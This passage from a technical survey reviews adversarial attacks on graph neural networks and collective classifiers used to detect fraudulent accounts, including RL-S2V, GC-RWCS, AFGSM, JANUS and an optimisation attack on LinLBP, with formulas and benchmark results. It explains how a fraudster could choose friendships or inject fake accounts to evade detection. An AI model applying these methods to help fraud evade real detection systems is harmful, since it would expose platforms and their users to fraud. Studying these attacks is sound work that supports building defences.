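The difference in success must therefore have another cause. One possible cause is that SepAttack uses the weights of the trained GCN, while Nettack normally trains its own linear surrogate. Nettack's co-occurrence test may also block some effective changes, and Nettack can switch to a different target class during the attack. The experiment with random factors does not identify the cause, because it concerns the attack on the whole graph. Until someone else repeats the comparison with equal access to the trained model, the 20 wins are better evidence that SepAttack is fast than that it has a better rule for choosing features.

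Even SepAttack failed on more than three quarters of the Cora targets after five changes. This agrees with Zügner and colleagues' finding that changing edges is more effective than changing features. On a social network, though, editing a profile may be much easier than persuading a stranger to accept a friend request, so a weaker feature attack can still be worthwhile.

### The assumptions side by side

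Authors disagree about which of these attacks count as evasion. Chen and colleagues tested FGA on a retrained GCN, and Alom and colleagues call GOttack a poisoning attack, but Mafi and colleagues list both under evasion. This is because these two methods, like Nettack, choose their changes using weights trained on the clean graph, as in an evasion attack, but their inventors test the result on a retrained network, as in a poisoning attack. The last column of the table follows the inventors' use where they state it.

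| Method | Attacker's knowledge | What it changes | Budget | Evasion or poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | Graph, features and training labels; trains a surrogate | Edges and features, for one target | Number of changes, all at equal cost, plus two plausibility tests | Both; main results after retraining |
| FGA | Graph, features and labels; gradients of a trained GCN | Edges, for one target | Number of edges | Poisoning in the inventors' tests; Mafi and colleagues list it as evasion |
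| Integrated gradients | Graph, features and gradients of a trained GCN | Edges or features | Number of changes | Computed on fixed weights, as in evasion |
| PGD | Graph, features and gradients of the classifier | Edges, for one or many targets; a variant changes features | Number of edges, or total size of feature changes | Both |
| SGA | Subgraph around the target and gradients of a model | Edges, for one target | Number of edges | Computed on fixed weights, as in evasion |
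| PR-BCD | Graph, features and gradients of a model | Edges, on large graphs | Number of edges | Evasion |
| GOttack | Graph, features and training labels; trains a surrogate | Edges at one target | Number of edges, all at equal cost | Poisoning; Mafi and colleagues list it as evasion |
| SepAttack | Graph, features and trained weights | Features, for one target or the whole graph | Number of flips, or total size of the change | Both, according to its inventors |

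## GNN attacks that need less access: queries, restricted nodes and injected nodes

Nettack and similar attacks need the operator's trained weights or enough labelled nodes to train a surrogate. A fraudster may have neither, but he may still see how the classifier labels his accounts, and he knows that any GNN spreads features along edges. If he can't alter the relevant accounts, he can open new ones. Researchers have built attacks that use each of these weaker kinds of access, though some need more access than their descriptions suggest.

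### Learning from the classifier's labels

Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, proposed RL-S2V, an attack that doesn't need the classifier's weights, gradients or probabilities. The attacker sees the graph and the node features, submits an altered graph, and gets back only the label the classifier gives the target. The attacker uses many such trials to learn a rule for choosing which edges to change.

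RL-S2V treats the attack as a sequence of decisions. The state is the target node and the graph as altered so far, and each action adds or deletes one edge. After m actions, the attacker receives a reward of +1 if the classifier mislabels the target and −1 if it does not. There is no reward before then, so the attacker has to work out which actions contributed to the result.

Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, does this with a function Q(s, a). It estimates the final reward if the attacker takes action a in state s and makes the best choices from then on. The correct function satisfies

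Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

where r is the immediate reward and s′ the state that follows. At the last edge there is no next state, so Q is just the reward. At the edge before it, Q is the best value still available, and so on back to the start. Suppose the budget is two edges. After deleting edge x, no second change can flip the label, so Q = −1. Adding edge y doesn't flip the label either, but it makes a successful second change possible, so Q = +1. A search that looked only at the label after each change could not tell x from y.

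The number of possible edges is a difficulty here too. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of nodes, so RL-S2V chooses the two ends of an edge separately. One function scores every node as the first end, and another scores every node as its partner:

Q₁(s, u) = max over v of Q₂(s, u, v)

If both functions are exact, this finds the same edge as a search over all pairs, but it scores only about 5,400 nodes per edge on Cora. Both functions are GNNs that compute a vector for each node from its surroundings, so the attacker can apply them to targets not used in training.

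In the node classification tests, the attacker could delete only one edge, within two hops of the target. A single deletion involves no sequence to plan, so these tests cover the label-only reward and the two-step choice but not the planning. The table gives a GCN's accuracy in per cent. Finance is a graph of one day's transactions on an e-commerce site, with 2.4 million nodes for buyers, sellers and credit cards, and the classifier must identify abnormal transactions.

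| Attack | Citeseer | Cora | Pubmed | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 81.0 | 79.9 | 88.7 |
| Random deletion | 67.6 | 78.5 | 79.0 | 87.4 |
| Deletion by gradient (white-box) | 63.0 | 71.3 | 72.4 | 86.3 |
| RL-S2V (labels only) | 62.7 | 71.2 | 72.8 | 85.4 |
| Best possible deletion | 62.5 | 70.7 | 71.8 | 85.2 |

RL-S2V did 88% to 98% as much damage as the best single deletion, and about as much as an attack that used the model's gradients. Hiding the gradients therefore gave the operator almost no protection. Limiting the attacker to one deletion protected far more nodes than hiding the gradients did, since even the best deletion lowered accuracy by only 3 to 10 percentage points.

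Dai and colleagues then applied the learned rule to new targets without further queries. On Cora, it lowered accuracy from 80.2% to 75.0%, while the best possible deletions would have lowered it to 70.8%. On Finance, the rule lowered accuracy to 89.1%, much closer to the best possible result of 88.9%.

On a live social network, each query means changing real friendships and waiting to see whether the site flags the account, and a reward of −1 may mean that the account is lost. The attacker in these tests trained on about 1,000 targets, each of which needs at least one trial. The attacker could also delete any edge within two steps of the target, including a friendship between two strangers. RL-S2V assumes less knowledge of the classifier than Nettack does, but the attacker in these tests had more power over the graph than a fraudster usually has.

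### Choosing nodes without any answers

Ma, Ding and Mei (2020), in *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, rule out queries as well. Their attacker sees the graph but not the model's weights, predictions or training labels. The attacker can change the features of at most 1% of the nodes, excluding the best-connected ones, because a fraudster is more likely to control a few bots than a celebrity's account. The attack is untargeted evasion because it tries to cause as many errors as possible across the graph without changing the classifier's weights.

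The attacker makes the same change to the features of every node he selects, which leaves only the choice of nodes. Ma and colleagues base it on a random walk in which the walker stays put or moves to a neighbour, all with equal probability. If M is the matrix of these probabilities and L the number of steps, the importance score of node i is

I_i = Σ_j [M^L]_{ji}

If one walker starts at each node, I_i is the expected number of walkers at node i after L steps. For a centre node with three neighbours that have no other neighbours, the one-step score is 1/4 + 3 × 1/2 = 1.75 for the centre and 1/2 + 1/4 = 0.75 for each neighbour.

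The score is a guide to GNNs because a GCN that averages over neighbours mixes features in the same proportions. Without ReLU, the features of node i enter the output for node j with weight [M^L]_{ji}, where L is the number of layers. Ma and colleagues show that, to first order, the expected change in the classification loss is a constant times I_i. Their proof assumes that every node's label follows the same distribution and that the classifier's chance of predicting each class depends only on the true class. Only the constant depends on the model's weights, so the attacker can rank the nodes from the graph alone.

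As predicted, the loss rose almost in proportion to the strength of the feature change when Ma and colleagues attacked the highest-scoring nodes of Citeseer, but the accuracy soon stopped falling. A misclassified paper counts as one error however confident the classifier is in the wrong answer, whereas the loss keeps rising with that confidence. High-scoring nodes also tend to influence the same neighbours. Suppose nodes a and b each flip the same 20 papers, while node c has a lower score and flips 12 others. Attacking a and c then causes 32 errors, compared with 20 for a and b.

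The corrected method, GC-RWCS, treats this as a coverage problem. For each node, the attacker marks the 30 nodes with the most influence on it after four steps of the walk. A candidate's score is the number of times it was marked. The attacker picks the candidate with the highest score, removes the nodes it covers from the count, excludes its direct neighbours from later picks, and counts again. Ma and colleagues prove that the number of errors has approximately diminishing returns if the graph is homophilous and the feature change is large, and greedy selection is provably close to optimal for such functions.

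The next table shows accuracy in per cent after an attack on 1% of the nodes, where the attacker cannot choose any of the 10% of nodes with the highest degree. The version of JK-Net used here is a seven-layer GNN that concatenates the outputs of all its layers to make its final prediction.

| Choice of nodes | Cora, GCN | Cora, JK-Net | Citeseer, GCN | Citeseer, JK-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.6 | 86.2 | 75.1 | 72.9 |
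| Random | 81.3 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 60.8 |
| Highest permitted degree | 78.2 | 60.7 | 67.5 | 52.5 |
| Random-walk score | 79.5 | 71.2 | 69.9 | 60.8 |
| Corrected score (GC-RWCS) | 78.5 | 52.7 | 65.1 | 46.6 |

Without the correction, the score did no better than random choice on JK-Net, and in all four columns it did worse than picking nodes with many edges. With the correction, it was the best method in three columns and level with picking nodes with many edges in the fourth, GCN on Cora. The two-layer GCN still lost only 7 to 10 points, compared with 26 to 34 for JK-Net. A likely reason is that JK-Net's seven layers carry the altered features further.

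Ma and colleagues used the classifier's gradients to construct the feature change, which is a large exception to the claim that the attack needs no access. They averaged the gradients over all nodes, picked the 2% of features with the largest averages, and shifted each by 1 in the harmful direction. They regard this as a stand-in for domain knowledge, such as a fraudster's sense of which profile details look normal, but a fraudster's guesses may be much worse than averaged gradients. The shift also ignores a feature's existing value, so a word feature that should be 0 or 1 can end up at −1 or 2. The experiments are good evidence that an attacker can choose nodes using only the graph, but weaker evidence that he can carry out the whole attack without seeing the model.

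### Adding new nodes

In node injection, the attacker adds new nodes without changing existing nodes or edges. This adds rows to the feature matrix and both rows and columns to the adjacency matrix, and the attacker can choose their entries freely within a budget.

*Fake Node Attacks on Graph Convolutional Networks* (2018) presents adding fake nodes as more realistic than modifying existing ones, because changing someone else's links or features means hacking an account or a server, while anyone can register a new account. The attack is white-box because it requires the gradients of the trained GCN. The attacker starts with fake nodes that have no features or edges. At each step, he computes the gradient for every possible edge and feature of the fake nodes, then adds the edge and the feature with the largest predicted increase in the attack loss.

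For a group of 100 targets, the attacker could add fake nodes equal to 2.5% of the graph's nodes (68 on Cora), with ten edges each on average. The GCN's accuracy on the targets fell from 81% to 3% on Cora and from 73% to 4% on Citeseer. Fake nodes with random edges and features left accuracy at 79% on Cora. For a single target, three fake nodes with about five edges each brought the average accuracy down to 8% on Cora and 9% on Citeseer. When the operator retrained on the altered graph, accuracy on the group of 100 was still 4% on Cora and 8% on Citeseer.

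The attack was less effective against targets with many neighbours. Accuracy fell from 78% to under 4% for targets with at most five edges, but stayed at 100% for those with more than 20. A few fake neighbours make up only a small share of a large neighbourhood. Few nodes in a citation graph have more than 20 edges, so the 100% figure is probably based on a handful of targets.

Fake nodes may also be detectable from their features. A variant called Greedy-GAN trains a second network to tell fake features from real ones and penalises features that the network recognises as fake. On Cora, this lowered the F1 score of a separate detector (which is 1 for perfect detection) from 0.67 to 0.47. The attack weakened only slightly, with the GCN's accuracy rising from 3% to 9%.

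### AFGSM: computing the fake node directly

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Attack on Graph Data by Injecting Vicious Nodes*, introduce the approximate fast gradient sign method (AFGSM), which does not use the trained GCN and avoids most of the computation. The attacker sees the graph, the features and the training labels, and trains the same linear surrogate as Nettack, Â²XW. The attacker then injects fake nodes one at a time to change the label of one target.

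The approximation is that adding a single node leaves the degrees of all existing nodes unchanged. The target's class scores are then linear in the fake node's features when its edges are fixed, and in its edges when its features are fixed. Setting every variable with a positive coefficient to 1 and the rest to 0 maximizes a linear function of 0/1 variables.

For the features, this means choosing from those whose weight for the wrong class exceeds their weight for the correct class. The edges only scale the effect, so the attacker computes the list of such features once. Each fake node may have at most as many features as an average real node, and it may not combine two features that never occur together in the original graph. AFGSM draws the permitted number at random from the list.

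For the edges, suppose the fake node f already has a link to the target t. Linking f to another node u then raises the margin of the wrong class by approximately

(1/√(d_f d_t)) × (m_u/√(d_f d_u) + a_ut m_f/d_u)

Here m_u is the wrong-class score minus the correct-class score, computed from u's own features, and m_f is the same for the fake node f. As before, d is a node's number of friends plus one, and a_ut is 1 if u and the target are friends and 0 otherwise. A node u is useful if its own features favour the wrong class, because those features reach the target through f. It is also useful if it is the target's friend, because the fake node's features then also reach the target through u.

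Suppose the target has three friends, and the fake account will have two links, one of them to the target. The fake account's features favour "normal" by 3. A fraudulent friend of the target, with two friends and a difference of −1, would add 0.29 × (−1/3 + 3/3) = 0.19 to the margin. A normal stranger with two friends and a difference of +3 would add 0.29 × 3/3 = 0.29, so AFGSM chooses the stranger. If the fake account's features favoured "normal" by 6, the target's friend would add 0.48, and AFGSM would choose the friend.

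The approximation is least accurate for nodes with few neighbours. If a node with one neighbour gains another, its scaling factor in GCN drops by 18%, from 1/√2 to 1/√3, and the formula ignores this change. This seems to have had a limited effect on the attack in tests. With ten fake nodes and 20 edges per target, AFGSM lowered a GCN's accuracy on 50 targets from 92.8% to 30.4% on Cora, and from 89.2% to 22.4% on Citeseer. An ordinary gradient attack adapted to injection, without the approximation, lowered accuracy to 25.6% and 15.6%. Retraining the surrogate after each new node lowered accuracy under AFGSM to 21.2% and 10.4%.

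These figures come from a GCN that Wang and colleagues retrained on the altered graph, so they measure poisoning, not evasion.

AFGSM's main advantage is speed. Its running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of nodes, and the slowest competing attack took about 3,000 times as long. AFGSM could therefore run on a sample of Reddit with 149,177 posts. For each target, the attacker could add one fake node for every two edges the target had, and as many new edges as it already had. For an average post, with about 70 edges, that means 35 fake nodes and 70 new edges. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 57.2%. The attacker could not design features in this test because Reddit's features are preprocessed numbers.

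That restriction matters more for injection than for Nettack, because an attacker chooses nearly all the features of an injected node, whereas Nettack can change only a few features of an existing one. When Wang and colleagues sampled the injected nodes' features from real nodes and optimised only the edges, the attack became much weaker on the citation graphs as well.

### JANUS: one node and one edge

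*JANUS* (Zhang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning, as RL-S2V does, and its attacker can add only one node and one edge. The attacker sees the graph and the features but not the classifier's weights, and can query the classifier. The weights stay fixed, so this is evasion in the strict sense. The reward is the increase in the classifier's loss, plus a bonus for a wrong label. Computing that loss requires the predicted probability of the correct class, so labels alone are not enough, and JANUS needs more from each query than RL-S2V does.

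One network generates the new node's features from the target's neighbourhood, then chooses where to connect the node. Another network estimates the expected reward, which makes the learning signal less noisy. Two penalties are meant to keep the new node inconspicuous. The local penalty measures the distance between the new node's features and those of real nodes near the target. Zhang and colleagues describe it as optimal transport, a way to compare whole distributions, but with a single new node, the minimum in their formulation is just the squared distance to the nearest sampled real node. The global penalty comes from a discriminator trained to distinguish altered subgraphs from real ones, and from hidden codes that the discriminator must be able to recover from the result.

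With one injected node and one edge, JANUS raised a two-layer GCN's misclassification rate from 19.1% to 60.7% on Cora and from 25.1% to 66.9% on Citeseer. AFGSM reached 26.1% and 39.9% under the same budget. This comparison puts AFGSM at a disadvantage, because its method of choosing edges doesn't help in a direct attack with only one edge.

JANUS did better still on graphs with continuous features, which let a single neighbour change the target's average a lot. It reached 89.5% on Pubmed and 98.6% on a graph of Amazon products, compared with 41.0% to 66.9% on the four graphs with 0/1 features. *Fake Node Attacks on Graph Convolutional Networks* reports a similar effect on Reddit. Injecting nodes cut the accuracy of GraphSAGE, a GNN that samples neighbours, from 98% to 7%, while changing existing edges cut it only to 95%.

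The penalties seem to work. On the product graph, a standard anomaly detector distinguished JANUS's nodes from real ones no better than chance (an AUC of 0.48, where 0.5 is guessing), but it scored 0.90 against an older attack that was also designed to hide its nodes.

More surprisingly, removing both penalties lowered the success rate on Citeseer from 66.9% to 43.2%. The penalties probably help training by giving the generator a clear signal when the reward is weak. This is a simpler explanation than Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that stealth makes an attack more effective. A penalty for looking unusual cannot create stronger attacks than those available without it, so the version without penalties must have failed to find the best ones. If the penalties do help training in this way, a better search without them might do more damage than JANUS does, although its nodes would be easier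 to spot.

### Is injection the more realistic assumption?

An injected account can affect other accounts' labels only if it is connected to the graph, so the argument that injection is practical because accounts are easy to open is incomplete. The attacker also needs edges, and how easy they are to get depends on the site. Anyone can cite a paper or review a product without asking, but a Facebook friendship needs the other person's consent. On Twitter a fake account can follow anyone, but an unreturned follow adds no edge to Wang and Gong's graph. Most of the injection results above come from citation graphs, where edges are easy to add.

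Who owns the target also matters. *Fake Node Attacks on Graph Convolutional Networks* assumes an attacker who wants to change the labels of other people's accounts. A fraudster usually wants to protect his own account, and he can accept the friend requests that his fake accounts send it. But he can also edit that account's edges without hacking, so the argument that injection is more realistic than Nettack's direct attack is much weaker in his case.

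Under Wang and Gong's graded costs, AFGSM's standard budget of 20 edges would cost 1,010 if ten edges led to the fraudster's own target and ten to uncompromised normal users. JANUS's single edge would cost 1 if it led to the fraudster's own account. Neither figure includes opening and maintaining the accounts.

Some users will refuse links from injected nodes. Wang and colleagues mention Facebook users who block requests from people with whom they share no friends, and they tested AFGSM without direct links to the target. It still caused errors but was much less successful. However, real fraudsters do get links from normal users. The 18 million mixed edges in the Twitter graph average more than 100 per suspended account. An attacker can probably count on some users accepting, but not on the particular users the algorithm selects, and none of these attacks allows for refusals.

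An attacker can write any profile he likes for a new account, but he can't give it years of past activity. If the classifier uses account history as a feature, the attacker has less of the freedom to choose features that makes injection effective in AFGSM's tests. The operator can also remove fake accounts, which deletes their edges and ends the protection they give the target.

A single link from a new account to the fraudster's own target is worthwhile against a GCN because of the new account's features. LinLBP in its basic form ignores features, so injection against it has to work through links to other accounts.

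## Attacks built for collective classification

Unlike basic LinLBP, some collective classifiers use node features as well as edges. *Convex Adversarial Collective Classification* (Torkamani and Lowd, 2013) studies an attack on one of these, the associative Markov network (AMN). The attacker edits binary attributes of the nodes, such as whether a web page contains a certain word, but does not change the edges. Wang and Gong (2019) describe their work on the LinLBP attack as the first systematic study of attacks on collective classification that change the edges.

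### Changing attributes in an associative Markov network

An AMN scores every possible labelling of the whole graph and chooses the one with the highest score. Each attribute of a node adds a learned weight that depends on the node's label, and each edge adds a bonus if both ends have the same label. The bonus is never negative, which builds homophily into the model.

Suppose page A has an attribute worth 2 for the label "spam", page B has one worth 0.5 for "normal", and a link between them is worth 1 if their labels agree. Labelling both pages as spam scores 2 + 1 = 3, labelling only A as spam scores 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, and labelling both as normal scores 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. The AMN therefore labels both as spam. If the spammer deletes the attribute from A, labelling both as spam scores only 1, while labelling both as normal still scores 1.5. One edit to A therefore changes the labels of both pages.

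The attacker may change at most D attributes across the graph. Finding the edits that cause the most errors is usually too hard to do exactly, so the attacker maximises a related quantity:

h(x′, y) − h(x′, ŷ) + (number of nodes where y and ŷ differ)

Here h is the AMN's score, x′ the edited attributes, ŷ the true labelling and y any other labelling. The attacker chooses x′ and y together to make a very wrong labelling score much better than the true one. If attributes and labels may take fractional values, this is a linear program, which can be solved quickly. Torkamani (2013), in a project report with the same title, proves that with two classes the program always has a whole-number solution, so allowing fractions does not weaken the attack.

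Edges do not fit into this program. An edge only makes its two ends more likely to agree, so it is not evidence for either class. Torkamani explains that treating edges as variables breaks the associative form his proof depends on, and he expected the resulting problem to be non-convex. Later work on AMNs considered attacks on edges.

Torkamani tested the attack on synthetic graphs, political blogs and Reuters news articles, with budgets of up to 25% of the attributes present. The attacker knew the trained weights. With a small budget, the ordinary AMN made fewer errors than a classifier that ignored edges and had been trained to withstand attribute changes, but with a larger budget it made more. On the blogs, the AMN's error rate jumped once the attacker had flipped enough labels for the links to cause errors on neighbouring blogs. Random changes had little effect on any of the classifiers.

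Torkamani and Lowd designed the attack mainly to build a defence. They trained the AMN against the worst edits the linear program could find, and the resulting classifier did better under attack than the alternatives in almost every test. When there was no attack, training against a 20% budget raised the error rate by less than 1% on the synthetic graphs and Reuters, and slightly lowered it on the blogs.

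Attribute changes can also affect edges indirectly, if the graph is built from the attributes. *A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning* (2019) considers an attacker who changes either the labels or the attributes used by label propagation, another collective method. The classifier's operator gives nodes i and j an edge of weight exp(−γ‖x_i − x_j‖²), where x_i is node i's attribute vector, so changing a node's attributes changes the weights of its edges. On a social network, by contrast, friendships exist independently of profiles, so a fraudster has to change them directly. *Influence-Driven Data Poisoning in Graph-Based Semi-Supervised Classifiers* (2020) also studies poisoning of label propagation and the related method of label spreading.

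### The LinLBP attack as an optimisation problem

The LinLBP attack starts with a set T of target accounts, all fraudulent, that the attacker wants LinLBP to label as normal. For each pair of nodes u and v, the variable B_uv is 1 if the attacker changes their connection and 0 if he leaves it alone. A change means adding the edge if it is absent and deleting it if it is present, at a cost C_uv. The attacker's problem is then

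minimise Σ B_uv C_uv, subject to FNR = 1 and Σ_v B_uv ≤ K for every node u

The first constraint requires every target to evade detection, and the second allows at most K changes per node.

Solving this exactly is impractical. Wang and Gong's Facebook graph has 8,078 nodes, including the fraudulent accounts they added, so there are about 33 million node pairs, each with its own yes-or-no variable. The FNR is also hard to optimize because it changes only when a label flips, so a small improvement in a target's score may not affect it.

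Wang and Gong therefore solve an easier problem. The attacker considers only pairs that include a target, which leaves about 800,000 on Facebook with 100 targets. Each B_uv may take any value between 0 and 1 during the search. LinLBP labels a target normal when its posterior score p_u is negative, so the constraint on the FNR becomes a penalty on the targets' scores:

minimise Σ B_uv C_uv + λ Σ_{u∈T} p_u

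The constant λ sets how much cost the attacker accepts to lower a score. Unlike Torkamani and Lowd's relaxation, this one is not guaranteed to reach the best whole-number solution.

With the penalty, the attacker continues to gain from lowering a target's score below zero, when the target already evades detection. The attack therefore may not find the smallest set of changes that hides the targets. In the tests on Facebook, Enron and Epinions, the attacker made between 1,705 and 2,000 of the 2,000 permitted changes, even where every target evaded detection. Fewer changes might have been enough in those cases.

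A further difficulty is that the exact effect of one new edge involves the whole graph, because LinLBP sums over walks of every length. To avoid calculating it, the attacker alternates between two steps. He first updates the scores with one round of LinLBP on the graph as altered so far:

p^(t) = q + w|A − B^(t−1)| p^(t−1)

The matrix |A − B| is the altered adjacency matrix, with a 0 where the attacker has deleted an edge and a 1 where he has added one. He then holds the scores p^(t) fixed and adjusts B to lower the objective in the next round. Because the scores are fixed, a target's next score depends only on its immediate neighbours. More distant nodes gradually influence the target's score as the attacker repeats the two steps.

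### Which edges the attacker changes

Take a target u and a node v that is not a target. In the next round, v contributes w|A_uv − B_uv|p_v to the target's score. If the two are not connected, this is wB_uv p_v, and the derivative of the objective with respect to B_uv is

C_uv + λwp_v

If they are already connected, the contribution is w(1 − B_uv)p_v and the derivative is

C_uv − λwp_v

Wang and Gong combine the two cases in one formula that contains the sign of B_uv − A_uv. For an absent edge with B_uv = 0, that sign is 0, so only the cost would remain and the attacker would have no reason to add edges. Since B_uv cannot go below 0, the derivative given here is the relevant one, for an increase.

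With the paper's values of λ = 1,000 and w = 0.01, and a cost of 1, the derivatives are 1 + 10p_v for adding an edge and 1 − 10p_v for deleting one, where p_v is the other node's score. A change helps the attacker when its derivative is negative, so adding an edge helps if p_v is below −0.1, and deleting one helps if p_v is above 0.1.

For example, adding an edge to a normal account with a score of −0.5 has a derivative of −4, and deleting an edge to a fraudulent friend with a score of 0.3 has a derivative of −2. Both changes are worth making, but adding the edge is better. Adding an edge to a normal account with a score of −0.05 is not worth making, because its derivative is +0.5.

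Accounts on the operator's list of normal users are useful from the start because their prior score is −0.5. An unlabelled account with five friends on that list, and none on the list of fraudsters, reaches only −0.025 in the first round. It becomes useful later if the scores of many of its other friends also turn negative.

Pairs of targets must be treated separately because each pair appears in the calculation twice, once for each node. Wang and Gong assign half the cost to each node, which moves the thresholds to −0.05 and 0.05. The attacker changes the connection only if the calculations for both nodes favour the change.

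For each target, the attacker takes four gradient steps of size 0.1. After each step he projects the values, as in PGD, so that each lies between 0 and 1 and they sum to at most K. After the fourth step he rounds values above 0.5 to 1 and the rest to 0, keeping at most the K largest. A value that starts at zero can pass 0.5 in four steps only if the derivative is below −1.25. With the numbers above, this requires the other node's score to be below −0.225, so the attacker skips some edges that would give him a small net gain.

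This calculation explains why, in the experiments, the attack had little or no effect when λ or the step size was too small, and why their exact values hardly mattered once both were large enough. The Facebook graph needed a smaller λ than the others, and Wang and Gong suspect that this is because it is denser. The formula supports this explanation if accounts with more friends have larger scores in absolute value, because a smaller λ is then enough to make the derivative negative.

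The original problem limits changes to K at every node, but the attacker applies the limit only when choosing changes for the targets. All 100 targets could therefore befriend the same normal account, which the operator would easily notice.

The attacker repeats the process for at most ten rounds, stopping early if the FNR stops changing. Each round requires one pass over the edges and, for each target, a number of operations roughly proportional to the number of nodes. This is fast enough for graphs with millions of accounts.

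### The test graphs and the cost of changes

The Facebook, Enron and Epinions graphs contain only genuine users, email addresses and reviewers. To create fraudulent nodes, Wang and Gong copied each graph, including its edges, and connected the copy to the original with 10,000 random edges. They gave LinLBP the labels of 100 genuine and 100 fraudulent nodes. Without an attack, LinLBP detected every target on all three graphs.

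Copying gives fraudulent and normal nodes the same structure, so structural differences between them cannot influence the result. But it also means that each fraudulent account is connected to other fraudulent accounts in the same pattern as a real person is to friends, and real fraudsters' accounts may be connected quite differently. On the Twitter graph, where the fraudulent accounts are real, the attack produced false negative rates of 0.82 to 0.88.

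The attacker had 100 targets and could make K = 20 changes for each. Wang and Gong selected the targets in three ways. "Random" targets came from anywhere in the fraudulent half. "Connected" targets were a random fraudulent node and the nodes reached by following edges outwards from it. "Close" targets were the fraudulent nodes with the shortest total distance to all normal nodes.

They also compared three cost models. Under equal costs, every change cost 1. Uniform costs were random numbers between 1 and 10. Graded costs were 1 for a fraudulent account, 10 for a compromised account and 100 for an uncompromised one. The attacker had compromised 100 normal accounts in advance. For the graded costs, λ was 10,000.

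Two simpler attacks served as comparisons. In the Random attack, each target changed its connection with 20 randomly chosen nodes. In the Del-Add attack, each target first deleted up to 20 edges to fraudulent friends, then used any remaining changes to befriend random normal accounts.

### How many targets evaded detection

The table gives the FNR on the 100 targets. The last three columns are results for the LinLBP attack.

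| Graph | Targets | Random attack | Del-Add attack | Equal cost | Uniform cost | Graded cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Random | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Facebook | Connected | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Facebook | Close | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Enron | Random | 0.06 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Enron | Connected | 0.03 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
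| Enron | Close | 0.02 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Epinions | Random | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Epinions | Connected | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Epinions | Close | 0.02 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.86 |

On Facebook, with connected targets and equal costs, 94 of the 100 targets evaded detection, compared with 2 under the Random attack and 43 under Del-Add. The Random attack was bound to be weak because half of all nodes are fraudulent, so about half the new edges pushed a target's score in the wrong direction.

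Del-Add is a more useful comparison. It needs no scores, parameters or training labels, yet it hid up to 76% of the targets. It did worst on Facebook, where nodes have 44 friends on average. Many targets there would have used all 20 changes on deletions and still kept most of their fraudulent friends. The LinLBP attacker mostly added edges, with 1,747 additions and only 233 deletions in the test with connected targets and equal costs. Wang and Gong did not test an attack that used all 20 changes to befriend well-connected normal accounts. Such an attack would have shown more clearly how much of the LinLBP attack's advantage comes from the optimisation and how much from adding edges.

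Facebook was also the hardest graph for the LinLBP attack. Twenty changes affect a smaller share of a target's neighbourhood there than on Enron, where the average node has 11 neighbours, or Epinions, where it has 21. Choosing connected targets helped on Facebook, probably because each target that gets a negative score also lowers the scores of its friends. On Enron under equal costs, all targets evaded detection however Wang and Gong selected them.

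The FNR rose with K on every graph. It also rose with the number of random edges between the two halves before the attack, partly because LinLBP then missed more fraudulent accounts even without an attack. Adding targets hardly changed the FNR, but the total cost grew in proportion to their number.

### What the cost models show

Uniform costs restricted the attacker very little. Costs ranged from 1 to 10, but the average cost of the changes made was between 1.0 and 1.9 across the nine tests. With hundreds of thousands of pairs to choose from, the attacker could nearly always find low-cost ones.

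Graded costs had a larger effect, especially on Facebook. With λ = 10,000, adding an edge to a compromised normal account is worthwhile if the account's score is below −0.1, but adding one to an uncompromised normal account is worthwhile only if the score is below −1. A labelled normal account starts at −0.5. The attacker therefore relied heavily on accounts already compromised. The average cost per change was between 9 and 15, so at most about one change in seven could have involved an uncompromised normal account.

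The high FNRs under graded costs thus depend on the attacker starting with a large advantage, one compromised normal account for every target he wants to hide. The graded costs apply to each edge to such an account, but Wang and Gong do not vary the number of compromised accounts. An attacker with only five might achieve a much lower FNR.

The attacker seems to have considerable freedom in choosing edges. In the Facebook test with connected targets, he made nearly 2,000 changes under both equal and uniform costs, but only 156 were the same. The FNR was 0.94 in both cases, so very different sets of edges were equally effective. This suggests that a few refused friend requests would not ruin the attack, since the fraudster could try other accounts, but Wang and Gong did not simulate refusals.

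### Side effects of the attack

A friendship also passes the target's positive score to the normal account at the other end. Under equal costs, the share of normal nodes that LinLBP labelled fraudulent rose from 1% to 9–11% on Facebook, from 1% to 3% or 4% on Enron, and from zero to 10% on Epinions. The rise on Epinions amounts to about 7,600 normal reviewers. Wang and Gong call these increases slight, but an operator who suddenly flagged that many genuine users would probably investigate.

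The changes were less obvious near the targets. Wang and Gong measured the clustering coefficient, the share of pairs of an account's friends who are friends with each other. It should fall when a target befriends unrelated accounts. For connected targets, it fell from 0.540 to 0.492 on Facebook and from 0.634 to 0.632 on Enron. An operator would have trouble finding the targets from such small changes alone.

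### Attacking LinLBP with partial knowledge

So far the attacker knew LinLBP's parameters, its training labels and the complete graph. Wang and Gong also tested an attacker who lacked one or more of these, and reported the main results for Epinions, with connected targets and equal costs.

When the attacker had to guess the parameters, the choice of θ made almost no difference. The FNR was close to 1 when the guessed weight was close to the true value of 0.01, and it was still 0.88 when the guess was 0.5. On Epinions, where the average degree is 21, a weight of 0.5 is more than ten times the largest at which LinLBP could converge. The attacker's own scores would have grown from round to round, but the attacker must still have been able to use them to find useful normal accounts to befriend.

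Without the training labels, the attacker used a substitute list of his own accounts and a sample of others. As the list grew, the false negative rate rose quickly at first and then slowly, until it reached the level achieved with the real labels. The attacker does not seem to need the same labelled accounts as the operator, as long as his list marks roughly the same parts of the graph as normal.

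In the next test, the attacker could see only part of the graph. Starting from one normal account, the attacker collected a connected group containing a given percentage of all normal accounts. With 20%, the false negative rate (FNR) was already close to the result for the complete graph.

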